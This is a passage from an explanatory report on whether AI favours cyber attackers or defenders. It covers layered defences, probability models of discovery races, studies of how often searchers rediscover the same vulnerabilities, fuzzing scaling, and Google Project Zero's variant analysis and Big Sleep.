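Gaynor adds measures that limit what an intruder gains. Privilege separation gives each part of a system only the access it needs, so an attacker who captures one part must find further flaws to reach the rest. Hashing passwords, or storing them in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse, makes a stolen list less valuable. Both measures help defenders without removing flaws or closing channels.

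Some forms of containment do not depend on knowing how the attack works. Lohn mentions secure backups, paper ballots and manual controls. A hospital with a good offline backup can restore its records after a new kind of attack, though the backup cannot make stolen records secret again. Lohn warns that AI may weaken this protection. Self-driving cars without steering wheels would be hard to operate by hand after an attack, and people may forget how to do work that machines have taken over.

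#### How many barriers a new class defeats

How much layered defenses help against an unforeseen attack class depends on how many layers the class defeats. If four layers each independently stop half of all attacks, an attack has a 6.25% chance of success. That chance rises to 12.5% if the new class defeats one layer and 25% if it defeats two. If it defeats all four, the attack always succeeds.

FORCEDENTRY, an extraordinary exploit, got past some of the iPhone's defences, but its makers still needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Many software barriers assume that the processor will keep one program's secrets from another, and Spectre broke that assumption for all of them. Attackers would usually still have to get some code running on the victim's machine first, so barriers that kept them out were still useful. The number of layers a system has matters less than whether new attack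 classes tend to get past only some layers, as FORCEDENTRY did, or break an assumption that many layers share, as Spectre did. Defenders can prepare by choosing layers that rely on different assumptions, for example by backing up a software sandbox with a physically separate computer.

Sometimes attackers have only one barrier to defeat. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, let them read other people's private information from web servers. Lohn explains that the servers had few other defences at that point because they were meant to give users access to their own information. Heartbleed belonged to a known class of attack, and it did so much damage because of where the flaw was.

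### Why defenders cannot prove that they have finished

A working exploit proves that a system has a hole, but a search that finds nothing may have missed one. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that this asymmetry affects all of computer security, since observation can show that a system is insecure but never that an arbitrary system is secure.

Herley also concludes that defenders learn when they have done too little but find it hard to learn when they have done too much. One successful attack can refute the claim that a set of defences is sufficient, but no observation can refute the claim that a particular defence is necessary, because that would require a system that lacks the defence and is known to be secure. AI that suggests thousands of possible attacks could make this problem worse by prompting defenders to add precautions that nobody can show to be unnecessary.

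A failed search is some evidence that a flaw is absent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a program contains a certain kind of flaw, and that an AI would find the flaw 90% of the time if it existed. If the AI finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 9%. A second search that misses different things would lower it further, but one with the same blind spots would hardly change it. Defenders can estimate the detection rate for familiar flaws by testing the AI on examples, but they have no examples of an attack class that nobody has discovered. One Claude model had already searched Firefox when the next model found hundreds more flaws.

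The asymmetry also affects how easily each side can use AI. An attacker can check an AI's work by running the exploit, and can easily discard thousands of failures. A defender can check a reported flaw the same way, but has no similar test for a claim that a system is safe. Formal proofs come closest, but they cover only what their specifications describe.

### Eighteen differences between attack and defence

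Needing only one opening is just one of many differences between attackers and defenders. Lohn's table lists nine arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one, collected from earlier writing on cyber conflict. The two arguments in a row are not counterparts of each other.

| In the defender's favour | In the attacker's favour |
|---|---|
| Defenders design the systems in which attackers have to operate | One successful attack is enough |
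| Defenders can limit damage and recover | Attackers choose whom to attack |
| Defenders can watch their own networks | Attackers choose when to attack |
| Defenders can install all the computing power they can afford | Attackers choose their goal |
| Attackers must get past all the layers | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defenders have to keep systems working reliably |
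| Attacks take time | Defenders face more bureaucracy |
| Attackers risk retaliation | The same weakness recurs in many systems |
| Most attacks are illegal or socially unacceptable | Many systems depend on a few shared components |

Lohn does not add up the columns, and a total would be of little use because some items matter much more than others and their importance varies with the target. A criminal who wants money can choose whichever hospital or school has the weakest defences, but a government that wants to open a particular building's doors at a particular hour has much less choice.

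AI would change some of these differences more than others. Lohn expects it to help defenders trace attackers across the internet more than it helps attackers find targets, since targets are already easy to find. AI could also shorten attacks that now take months. Bureaucracy may limit defenders even if their AI is very fast, because somebody still has to approve new tools and risky decisions. Defenders also risk breaking what they protect. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many industries.

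The last two items in the attacker's column are especially important for new attack classes, though a fix can spread as widely as the weakness it repairs.

### The forecast that attackers would gain first

Guo, Potter and colleagues predicted in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) that AI would help attackers more than defenders in the short term. One reason they gave is that nearly every defensive tool can also be used to attack. An AI that looks for flaws to repair can also look for flaws to exploit, and one that installs patches automatically could learn to install malware.

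This alone would make the two sides equal, so the prediction rests on differences in how they can use the same tools. Attackers can rerun a failed attack with few consequences, but when a defender's AI watches for intruders, a false alarm may interrupt legitimate work and a missed intruder may cause the whole defence to fail. Attackers mainly want scale and can accept a tool that works on one target in a thousand, while defenders need reliability, which was then a weakness of AI. Distributing a repair also takes longer than launching an attack.

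Guo and colleagues also hypothesized that two AI searches of the same system may find different flaws because the models' output is partly random. Attackers could then exploit the flaws they had found while defenders were repairing others. Paddy's win over Brian also depends on the assumption that the two sides find different flaws.

They thought the balance could shift towards defence in the longer term. Defenders might get new models first, AI might write and verify patches, and each round of repairs would make the next flaw harder to find. Their forecast resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which attackers have the advantage early on and defenders have it later.

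Guo and colleagues were writing about much weaker AI. In the tests they reviewed, the best models could exploit flaws at the level of a security practitioner but rarely solved expert problems. More recent evidence from the first months of Project Glasswing does not fit their forecast well. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compared large American technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Relative to the others, the firms with access disclosed more than twice as many vulnerabilities as before and fixed reported flaws just as quickly. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

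The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change, however. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using, so attackers may have had as many successes as before. At least the extra disclosures did not give attackers new successes, which had been a reasonable fear. The firms also had a head start over most attackers, so the comparison shows what defenders can do with better AI than their opponents, but not what happens when both sides have the same model. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, looked at a broader range of security measures in 2026 and concluded that defenders may be gaining momentum, especially in software.

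### A contest between equal AI agents

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) gave attackers and defenders the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a website where people practise hacking. In each match, two teams received identical, deliberately vulnerable machines, and each had 15 minutes to protect its own machine while attacking the other's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent. The defending agents had full control of their machines, while the attacking agents started with only a network address.

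Each match had two teams, so there were 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence. Whether attack or defence did better depends on what counts as a successful defence.

| Outcome | Share of the 46 |
|---|---|
| The attacking agent gets into the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| The defending agent repairs at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| It repairs a flaw and all services keep running | 23.9% |
| It does both and no intruder gets in | 15.2% |

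When repairing one flaw counted as a successful defence, defenders did significantly better than attackers (*p* = 0.019, where *p* here is the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance). But defending agents often damaged their own machines, for example by changing login settings that had nothing to do with the flaw. When a successful defence also had to keep the services running, the advantage disappeared. Under the strictest definition of success, attackers were ahead by 13 percentage points, though this could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

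Balassone and colleagues concluded that an attacker's advantage is not inevitable. Their experiment is too small to rule out such an advantage, since the true gap under the strictest definition of a successful defence could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points in the defenders' favour to 30 in the attackers'. What counts as a successful defence is also open to dispute. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines (72%), and keeping attackers out is what matters most to a machine's owner. Most of those 33 do not count as complete defences, because the defending agent repaired nothing or interrupted a service. Some probably stayed safe only because the attacking agent was not skilled enough or ran out of time.

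The short matches favoured defence, because an attack usually takes several steps. Only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. People also had to step in when agents got stuck, and two of the seven researchers work for the company that developed the agents' software. The researchers suggest that language models are naturally better at recognising known patterns than at inventing attacks. Defending agents noticed all four SQL injection flaws and attacking agents exploited none of them, but four cases are thin evidence. Mythos Preview's record of writing exploits has since made the suggestion less plausible.

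The machines contained familiar kinds of flaws, such as command injection and unsafe file uploads. Neither side had to come up with a new attack class, so the contest did not test whether the argument holds for new classes.

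## How often two equal searchers find the same flaw, and who gets there first

Hacking contests with familiar flaws cannot show whether attackers or defenders would find a new attack class first. Simple probability can at least show what the outcome depends on, and records of who found which flaw show how much two searches tend to overlap.

### A race for one attack class

Suppose either side's AI could discover the same unknown attack class. Defenders find it at a rate *d* and attackers at a rate *a*, where a rate of one per year means that discovery takes a year on average. A side with that rate has a 63% chance of finding it within a year. The wait is random, like rolling a die until it shows a six, so months of failure do not make success more likely in the next month.

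The chance that defenders are first is their share of the combined rate:

P(defenders first) = *d* / (*d* + *a*)

If defenders and attackers search equally fast, defenders have a one-half chance of finding any given attack class first. Over ten separate classes, their chance of finding all ten first is 1 in 1,024. To raise that chance to one half, they would need a 93% chance on each class, which means searching about 14 times as fast as the attackers.

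Each rate is the combined search rate of everyone on that side. If nine groups of attackers each search as fast as the only defender, the defender's chance of being first falls to 10%. Having more defenders helps in the same way, but only if they share what they discover.

Losing the race is not always disastrous, because the harm depends on what attackers do before defenders learn of the attack class. Defenders who search at a rate of one discovery a year and lose will need another year on average to find the class themselves, but they may learn of it sooner if they notice an attack.

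### Head starts and fix times

Now give defenders a head start of *h* years. Attackers can win only if defenders discover nothing during that time, which has a probability of *e*^(−*dh*), where *e* is about 2.718. Attackers must then also win the race that follows, so

P(defenders first) = 1 − *e*^(−*dh*) × *a* / (*a* + *d*)

If each side averages one discovery a year and defenders start three months early, defenders have a 78% chance of finding nothing before attackers start. Attackers then make the first discovery half the time, or in 39% of all cases. The head start therefore raises the defenders' chance of being first from 50% to 61%.

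Fix time does the opposite. If protecting the systems takes *f* years and there is no head start, defenders have to discover the class first, and attackers then have to go another *f* years without discovering it:

P(defenders protected first) = *d* / (*d* + *a*) × *e*^(−*af*)

A fix time of three months lowers the defenders' chance from 50% to 39%.

Only the difference between the defenders' head start and their fix time matters. Defenders who start nine months early and take six months to fix what they find are in the same position as defenders who start three months early and fix it instantly. If the fix takes longer than the head start, it is as if the defenders had started late. This table shows their chance of being protected first when both sides search equally fast.

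| Head start minus fix time | One discovery a year each | One discovery a month each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 61% | 98% |
| 1 month | 54% | 82% |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| −1 month | 46% | 18% |
| −3 months | 39% | 2% |

In the right-hand column, both sides find flaws twelve times faster, so a fixed lead or delay matters more. A three-month lead gives defenders a modest advantage when a discovery takes a year, but it nearly decides the race when a discovery takes a month. A fix that takes three months too long helps attackers just as much. If AI makes discovery much faster while repairs stay slow, defenders could lose nearly every race against equally capable attackers.

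The formulas also assume that each side's luck is independent of the other's. Two copies of the same AI might instead reach the same discovery after about the same amount of work. In the extreme case, luck plays no part, and defenders win exactly when their head start exceeds the fix time.

### Emptying a pool of flaws

An attack class can contain many flaws, so defenders who know about the class still have to find the flaws in it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if there are 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share *s* of them, attackers find, on average, 100 × *s* × (1 − *s*) flaws that defenders miss.

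| Share that each side finds | Flaws only attackers hold | Chance that they hold at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The attackers' advantage peaks when each side has found half of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute this rise and fall to two effects they also see in land war. At low levels of effort, attackers exploit the gaps defenders have left, but at high levels defenders "saturate" the ground until few gaps remain. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but did not extend it along the Belgian frontier, and the German army exploited the gap. Cost was a significant reason France left it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done better in the same war if both sides had had twice the resources.

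The pattern appears only where saturation is possible. A warship cannot surround itself with a wall of interceptor missiles, because they would get in one another's way, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding missiles on both sides would keep favouring the attacker. Software seems more promising for defenders, but the table shows that even when each side has found 99% of the flaws, attackers probably still know of at least one that defenders have missed.

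It is also hard to tell how far along this path defenders have come, because that depends on how many flaws today's AI could find in the world's software. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. This reflects much more searching, but defenders may only be near the peak of the attackers' advantage if there are 200,000 such flaws, and they have hardly begun if there are ten million.

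### When new classes refill the pool

Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimism about the long run depends on defenders finding a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear. Real systems change constantly, and as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes, even a security repair can introduce a flaw. A new attack class adds flaws more abruptly, because it makes harmless-looking features of many existing systems exploitable at once.

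For a rough estimate from the race model, suppose both sides find any given flaw at the same rate *r* per year. Attackers find it first half of the time, and defenders then take another 1/*r* years on average to find it too. A flaw is therefore known only to attackers for an average of 1/(2*r*) years, counting the flaws that defenders find first as zero. If new classes and new code add *n* flaws a year, attackers will at any time know of about *n*/(2*r*) flaws that defenders have not found.

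If 100 new flaws appear each year and each side finds any given flaw at a rate of one a year, attackers have a stock of 50 flaws. AI that doubles the rate for both sides would cut that stock to 25. But if the same AI also opens up attack classes twice as fast, and so doubles the supply of new flaws, the stock returns to 50. Better AI on both sides reduces the attackers' stock only if it speeds up the search for flaws by a larger factor than it increases the supply of new ones.

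Fix time also limits how much defenders gain when both sides search faster. If defenders could repair flaws instantly, making both sides twelve times faster, from one a year to one a month, would cut the average time attackers can use a flaw from six months to about two weeks. With a fix time of three months, the same speedup cuts it only from nearly eight months to three. However fast the search becomes, the average cannot fall below the fix time unless defenders have a head start.

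### How often people rediscovered each other's flaws

These models assume the two searches are independent, but real searches may not be. Before AI could find flaws, several researchers tried to measure how often different people find the same one, mainly because governments wanted to know whether they could safely keep flaws secret for their own use. Keeping a flaw secret puts fewer people at risk if nobody else is likely to find it.

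The best evidence about secret flaws comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.76% of the vulnerabilities in the group's stockpile. The figure was 0.87% in a typical 90-day period and 40% over the full 14 years. Exploits remained usable for an average of 6.9 years after they were first discovered, but a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months.

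Ablon and Bogart suggest that overlap was low because people who sell or use exploits look for different flaws, with different methods, than people who publish their findings. Automated testing, for example, often finds different flaws than reading the code does. The flaws may also have been so plentiful that two searchers seldom found the same one, or so hard to find that few people could. Ablon and Bogart could not tell from their records how many other secret groups had the same flaws, so the true rate of rediscovery was probably higher than 5.76%.

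Another 2017 study, *Taking Stock* by Herr, Schneier and Morris, found that at least two people independently discovered 12.7% of the more than 2,600 vulnerabilities it covered. The study is well known for the estimate in its original version, which *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) summarised in July as 15% to 20% within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris revised that estimate in October after checking the Chrome browser's records by hand. Many apparent rediscoveries in Chrome were repeated reports from the same person or from Google's own automatic testing system.

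The share of serious flaws reported by more than one party varied widely between products. At least two parties had reported 77 of 352 in the Android operating system (21.9%), 14% of those in Firefox and 195 of 1,798 in Chrome (10.8%), but only two of 57 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Heartbleed, one of the best-known OpenSSL flaws, went unnoticed for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish company both found it within a few days of each other.

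These percentages are probably too low as well. Herr and colleagues could detect a rediscovery only between the original report and the public announcement of the flaw, because afterwards hardly anyone has a reason to report it again. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries they counted came in the first month.

The RAND figure is more relevant to a contest between attackers and defenders, because it compares a secret stockpile with what the public found. Herr and colleagues mostly compared people who were all trying to help the software's maker, often with the same testing tools. They also mention part of one real attacker's collection, the US National Security Agency hacking tools leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Somebody else had already found and used one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, but five are far too few to give a reliable rate.

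Researchers can use rediscovery rates to estimate what share of all flaws a group of searchers finds. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch, putting it back and checking what share of a second catch is marked. If searches are independent and outsiders find about 6% of a secret stockpile in a year, they also find about 6% of all such flaws in a year. In the pool model, this would put the defenders of 2017 far below the 50% at which more effort by both sides starts to favour them.

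Google's specialists saw more overlap a few years later. In *The ups and downs of 0-days*, a review of the 41 zero-days detected in the wild in 2022, Stone (2023) wrote that "bug collisions are high". Attackers were more often using the same vulnerabilities as one another, and researchers were reporting flaws that attackers later turned out to have already. She concluded that fixing one attacker's zero-day in a popular product was increasingly likely to break another attacker's exploit too. She gave no percentage. Her remark concerns the products that attract the most attackers, so it does not conflict with a low average across all software.

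### From single flaws to whole classes

All of these studies count individual flaws, but two searchers can discover the same attack class without finding any of the same flaws. Suppose a new class has 50 members in various products, and each side has a 10% chance of finding any one of them. There is about a 99% chance that both sides find at least one member, but a 60% chance that they find none in common. In that case, a study of rediscovery would find no overlap, even though both sides would almost certainly have an example of the class.

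If each side can recognise a member of a class when it sees one, this calculation suggests that classes with many members should be much easier to rediscover than single flaws, which would help defenders when attackers find a class first. But a searcher who lacks the right idea can examine all 50 examples and miss every one. Rediscovery rates for single flaws are therefore a poor guide to how often two sides will discover the same class.

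### How far AI searches overlap

Linus Torvalds said the "enormous duplication" among AI reports to the Linux project comes from different people using the same tools, Slashdot reported. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, gives the same explanation for his project's duplicates in his October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The Linux project has changed its rules accordingly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, people who find a vulnerability with AI should now treat it as public knowledge and send it straight to the programmers responsible, without going through the private security list.

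Different models find the same flaws much less often. The company Echo tested Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the same code from three widely used open-source projects, with the same tools and checks. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 121 distinct issues remained after Echo removed duplicates and false alarms. One issue was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and each of the other 100 was found by only one.

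From these counts, a second model would on average have found about 16% of the issues the first one found, close to the rate at which people rediscovered each other's flaws in the study by Herr and colleagues. Repeated runs of a single model overlapped far more in Simecek and colleagues' test, where one run found on average 68% of what four had found. That test was easier, and Echo's list of "potential" issues may still contain some that are not real vulnerabilities. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that defenders should run the model they expect attackers to use, not just an equally good one.

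The method used to estimate fish populations can also estimate how many issues the three projects contained. If the three models searched independently, an overlap of 16% would mean that each had found only about 16% of the issues, and that there were roughly 300 in total. More searching by both sides would then still help the attackers. But the models may not be independent. If each specialises in certain kinds of flaw, it may have found most flaws of those kinds, and the true total would be smaller.

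Even when the overlap between two models is low, many searchers can produce Torvalds' flood of duplicates. If nine other people search the same code and each has an independent 16% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 79%. A popular project attracts many more than nine searchers, and many of them use the same model. A secret flaw in the Linux kernel is therefore unlikely to stay secret for 6.9 years, but one in an obscure product might.

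AI security tools disagree even more than Echo's models did. Contrast Security, which sells software protection, found that the tools agreed on just 5% of their findings, according to *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026). Tools that raise many false alarms will disagree about those too, so this figure is a poor guide to how often they find the same real flaws.

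Google's Project Zero compared AI with fuzzing, an older method that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Google regularly uses both to test V8, the part of Chrome that runs the programs in web pages. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that in six months, Google's AI system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities in V8 and its fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. This kind of comparison tends to understate the overlap, presumably because a flaw that one tool finds may be gone before the other reaches it. When Project Zero directly tested how many known flaws both methods could find, the figure was about 60%.

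By either measure, fuzzing and AI each found many flaws that the other could not. Groß recommends that software makers use both. Attackers can use both too, and a defender who replaced fuzzing with AI would miss some flaws that an attacker could still find by fuzzing.

### Why new finds cost more than repeated ones

Fuzzing also provides the best measurements of what happens when a searcher adds more computers. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They estimated the effect of adding machines by assuming that twice as many could test twice as many inputs per minute and rescaling their results.

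Fuzzers could easily repeat earlier finds when given more machines, because doubling the machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws. In one set of programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what took one machine nearly six hours.

Finding additional flaws in the same time, however, required exponentially more machines. Each new flaw multiplied the number needed by a certain factor, perhaps two. Böhme and Falk illustrate this with an imaginary case in which Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines. It runs 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five more critical flaws and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find at most another five in a month.

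This is because some flaws are far easier to trigger than others. Searching for them is like drawing balls from an urn that contains many colours, some common and some extremely rare. The common colours appear almost immediately. After that, nearly every ball is a colour already drawn, and each new colour takes much longer to appear than the last.

This changes the prediction of the pool model, which treats all flaws as equally easy to find. Suppose attackers and defenders run the same fuzzer on the same number of machines. The attackers' inputs are then equivalent to a second batch of the defenders' own, so the number of flaws that only the attackers find equals, on average, the number that the defenders would have added by doubling their machines. If every doubling adds about the same number of flaws, the number that only the attackers find stays the same however many machines both sides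 run. In the imaginary Google case, it would be about three quarters of a flaw. Defenders would gain their advantage at high levels of effort only once even the rarest flaws had started to run out.

Under the same assumptions, however, defenders with ten times the attackers' machines would reduce that stock by about 86%, and defenders with a hundred times as many would nearly eliminate it. In Anderson's example, the defender, Brian, lost to Paddy despite having far greater resources, but that example assumed all the bugs were equally hard to find.

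These laws may not hold for AI that reads code and reasons about it, since it does not draw its ideas at random as a fuzzer draws inputs. Kim and colleagues' best model was speeding up when its budget ran out, the opposite of what the urn model would predict. A fuzzer also detects only the kinds of failure its makers programmed it to detect, usually crashes. A fuzzer that looks for crashes would not have found Spectre, however many machines ran it, because Spectre does not crash anything.

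A new kind of tool can also make rarely found flaws easy to find. Groß notes that AI has recently found hundreds and sometimes thousands of new bugs in programs that had already been extensively fuzzed. When a better AI appears, whoever has it first can easily find many new flaws. The next user of the same AI can find them again quickly and cheaply, so the first user's advantage lasts only until others get access, unless the first user has repaired the flaws by then.

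## Google Project Zero and the search for variants of known flaws

Finding a rare flaw from scratch can take enormous effort, but knowing about one flaw can help someone find others like it. Google's Project Zero has searched for flaws this way, and published its findings, for more than a decade. Its record shows how much defenders can achieve by learning from past attacks.

Google announced Project Zero in July 2014. Some Google employees had already been looking part-time for flaws that affected the whole internet, which had led to the discovery of Heartbleed. Evans (2014), who was recruiting for the team, wrote that attackers were using zero-days to target human rights activists and spy on companies, and that Google would now pay researchers to work full-time against such attacks. The researchers could study any software that many people relied on. They would report each flaw only to the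 software's maker, and later make the report public so that anyone could see how long the maker had taken to fix it.

The team's motto became "make 0-day hard". It tries to make attacks take more work, since nobody expects to make them impossible. Stone explains that an attacker whose exploit gets caught should have to find a new flaw, learn an unfamiliar part of the system and invent a new way to exploit it. If the maker repairs only the one flaw, the attacker just has to find a similar one and can reuse the same knowledge and method.

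Attackers try to limit this work. Five of the seven Android zero-days that Stone counted in 2021 were in the software that controls the phone's graphics chip. Android phones vary widely between manufacturers, but most use one of two graphics chips, so two exploits can reach most of them. Defenders can increase the work again. In 2019, three quarters of the Windows zero-days were in a single component, Win32k. Microsoft put more and more work into protecting it, and by 2021 Win32k's share had fallen to a fifth. Attackers now have to study many more components to keep the same access to Windows, according to *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024).

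### Four kinds of analysis

Stone (2022) recommends four kinds of analysis whenever defenders catch a zero-day. Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* describes four Internet Explorer flaws that a single group of attackers exploited between December 2018 and January 2020. These attacks show what each kind of analysis is for.

Root cause analysis is the search for the underlying mistake and how it got into the program. Internet Explorer used a component called JScript to run programs in web pages. JScript reclaims memory that a program has finished with, so it has to track which variables are still in use. Because it failed to track some of them, it could reclaim memory that the program would go on using, which gave attackers a way to interfere with the program.

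In variant analysis, researchers look for the same mistake elsewhere. They can search other code for the same pattern, read the faulty component more closely, or work out why a fuzzer missed the flaw and adjust the fuzzer. The four JScript flaws differed mainly in which variable went untracked and what the program was doing at the time. An attacker had to change only a few words of code to get from the September 2019 flaw to the January 2020 one.

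The third step, patch analysis, checks whether a patch fixes the root cause. Stone calls a patch "correct" if nobody can exploit the flaw after it, and "comprehensive" if it also covers all the variants. Microsoft's September 2019 patch was neither correct nor comprehensive. A short program that demonstrated the flaw still worked after the patch, and Microsoft had to issue another in November.

Finally, exploit technique analysis examines how attackers turn a flaw into control of a machine. The group used the same technique all four times, so it could fit each new flaw into an attack it had already built. Blocking the technique would have made even undiscovered JScript flaws less useful. Software makers block techniques less often than they patch flaws, partly because they need a copy of the exploit to study. Only five of the 58 zero-days from 2021 had a publicly available exploit sample.

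After four attacks, Microsoft patched a fifth flaw of the same type in April 2020. Stone blames such narrow repairs on poor incentives and a lack of time and money. In MIT Technology Review's *Google says it's too easy for hackers to find new security flaws*, another researcher, John Simpson, recalls a company that fixed one line of code and left the same kind of flaw on the next line.

### One clue for both sides

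Variant analysis of a single known flaw also led Tielei Wang and Xinru Chi to the Apple flaw that attackers later used against older Macs. Neither researcher worked for Apple, so skilled outsiders can evidently use the method without a maker's inside knowledge.

But attackers could have followed the same clue, because both sides can use a published flaw or patch to look for similar flaws. AI can speed up this work for attackers too. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports on a system that did so with no human involved. Defenders have one advantage at this stage, because a maker usually learns of a flaw before the public does and can look for variants before it releases the patch. A maker loses that advantage if it patches only the reported flaw.

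Defenders sometimes know of a flaw for years but don't fix it before attackers use it. Developers discussed one flaw in the Linux kernel on a public mailing list in 2016, and somebody wrote a patch, but nobody submitted it. Linux developers fixed the flaw in July 2021, after investigators had caught attackers using it against Android phones. By the end of 2021, Stone knew of three Linux kernel zero-days that attackers had used against Android, all of which Linux developers had known about before the attacks.

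### What the yearly reviews found

In mid-2019 Project Zero began a dedicated effort to learn from zero-days that attackers had used. Stone reviewed these zero-days and counted how many were closely related to flaws that were already public.

| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants of known flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| First half of 2022 | 18 | at least 9 (50%) |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 (41%) |

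The 2021 review has no comparable count, but Stone's finding that only two of that year's zero-days were novel points the same way.

Many of the variants existed because an earlier repair had failed. Some patches blocked the route that one exploit had taken but left another route to the same flaw open. Apple's developers fixed a flaw in Safari in 2013 but accidentally undid the repair in 2016, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022. In an iPhone component, a patch checked whether a number was too large but not whether it was too small. Stone concluded that better patches and tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days from the first half of 2022. More than a fifth of the year's zero-days were variants of flaws that attackers had already been caught using in 2020 or 2021.

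The other 24 zero-days of 2022 were not variants in this sense, and a search starting from published flaws might well have missed them. But they did not necessarily belong to new attack classes.

Google has since moved the reviews from Project Zero to its threat intelligence staff. The reviews for 2023 and 2025 do not count variants, so they don't show whether the share of variants has fallen. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) covers 90 zero-days from 2025, of which roughly 35% were memory corruption. Stone's figure for 2021 was 67%, but the two are hard to compare. Nearly half of the 2025 zero-days were in business products such as firewalls, where attackers often got in through simpler flaws. These flaws, which included SQL injection, were also of old types.

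Charrier and colleagues describe one flaw whose class "may be new publicly". An attacker who had taken over part of the Chrome browser on an Android phone could hide malicious data in a notification, and a powerful system service would unpack it. But the same team had already seen attackers use other flaws to escape Chrome by this route, so the case seems closer to a new technique than to a new attack class.

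### Attacks that nobody caught

The yearly counts depend heavily on what makers disclose. Apple began labeling exploited flaws in its security notices in November 2020, and Android did the same in January 2021. Stone estimates that without those labels she would have missed at least 12 of the 58 zero-days she counted for 2021, because the people who reported them were anonymous. She later raised the 2021 total to 69, and it reached 106 when Google combined its records with those of Mandiant, its security consulting business. Her finding that only two zero-days were novel is therefore based on little more than half of the 2021 zero-days now on record.

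The undetected attacks may also differ from the known ones. Stone asked whether investigators keep seeing familiar kinds of flaw because those are the kinds they know how to detect. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but suppose investigators catch half of the ordinary attacks and only one in 20 of the novel ones. The 56 ordinary zero-days they caught would then imply 112 in total, and the two novel ones would imply 40. Novel attacks would make up about 26% of the total, although they are only 3% of the detected cases.

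The record has some suspicious gaps. Spies have good reason to attack messaging apps, yet between 2014 and 2021 the public learned of only two zero-days in them. It had learned of none that targeted cloud services or processors, though researchers had been publishing processor attacks since Spectre. Attackers may not have needed such methods, or they may have used them without leaving traces investigators could recognise. Charrier and colleagues face a similar problem in explaining why browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025. They think browsers have become harder to attack and attackers better at hiding.

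Truly new attacks are probably rare, however, because an attacker gains little by inventing a new method while old ones still work, and even less by using it where somebody might notice. Stone found that published research also supports the view that attackers can usually rely on known kinds of flaw. This suggests that attackers would turn to new classes once defenders had closed off the old ones.

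### Big Sleep and automated variant analysis

Project Zero and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, built Big Sleep to search for vulnerabilities with a language model. In 2024 it found its first vulnerability in widely used software, a memory flaw in the database program SQLite. The researchers had shown the model recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that those changes had not fixed. This method, called variant analysis, suits a language model because starting from an example narrows the search. ITPro's *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* explains that other AI tools had already discovered other types of flaw, but Google knew of no earlier public case in which an AI agent had found an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

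In 2025 Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw, an integer overflow that years of fuzzing and manual review had missed. This time attackers already knew about the flaw. According to Techzine, Google's threat intelligence staff had seen signs that someone was preparing an attack but could not work out which flaw it would use until Big Sleep found it. Google said that attackers had been about to use the flaw and that this was probably the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attack of this kind. Because the attack did not happen, the public evidence of how close it was comes mainly from Google.

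Attackers discovered this flaw first, but defenders still protected systems in time because they had learned from their own intelligence work roughly where to look. An equally capable AI is likely to do better with such a hint than without one, so defenders who can observe attackers' preparations may be able to recover from a late start. They would get no such hint from attackers who left no trace.

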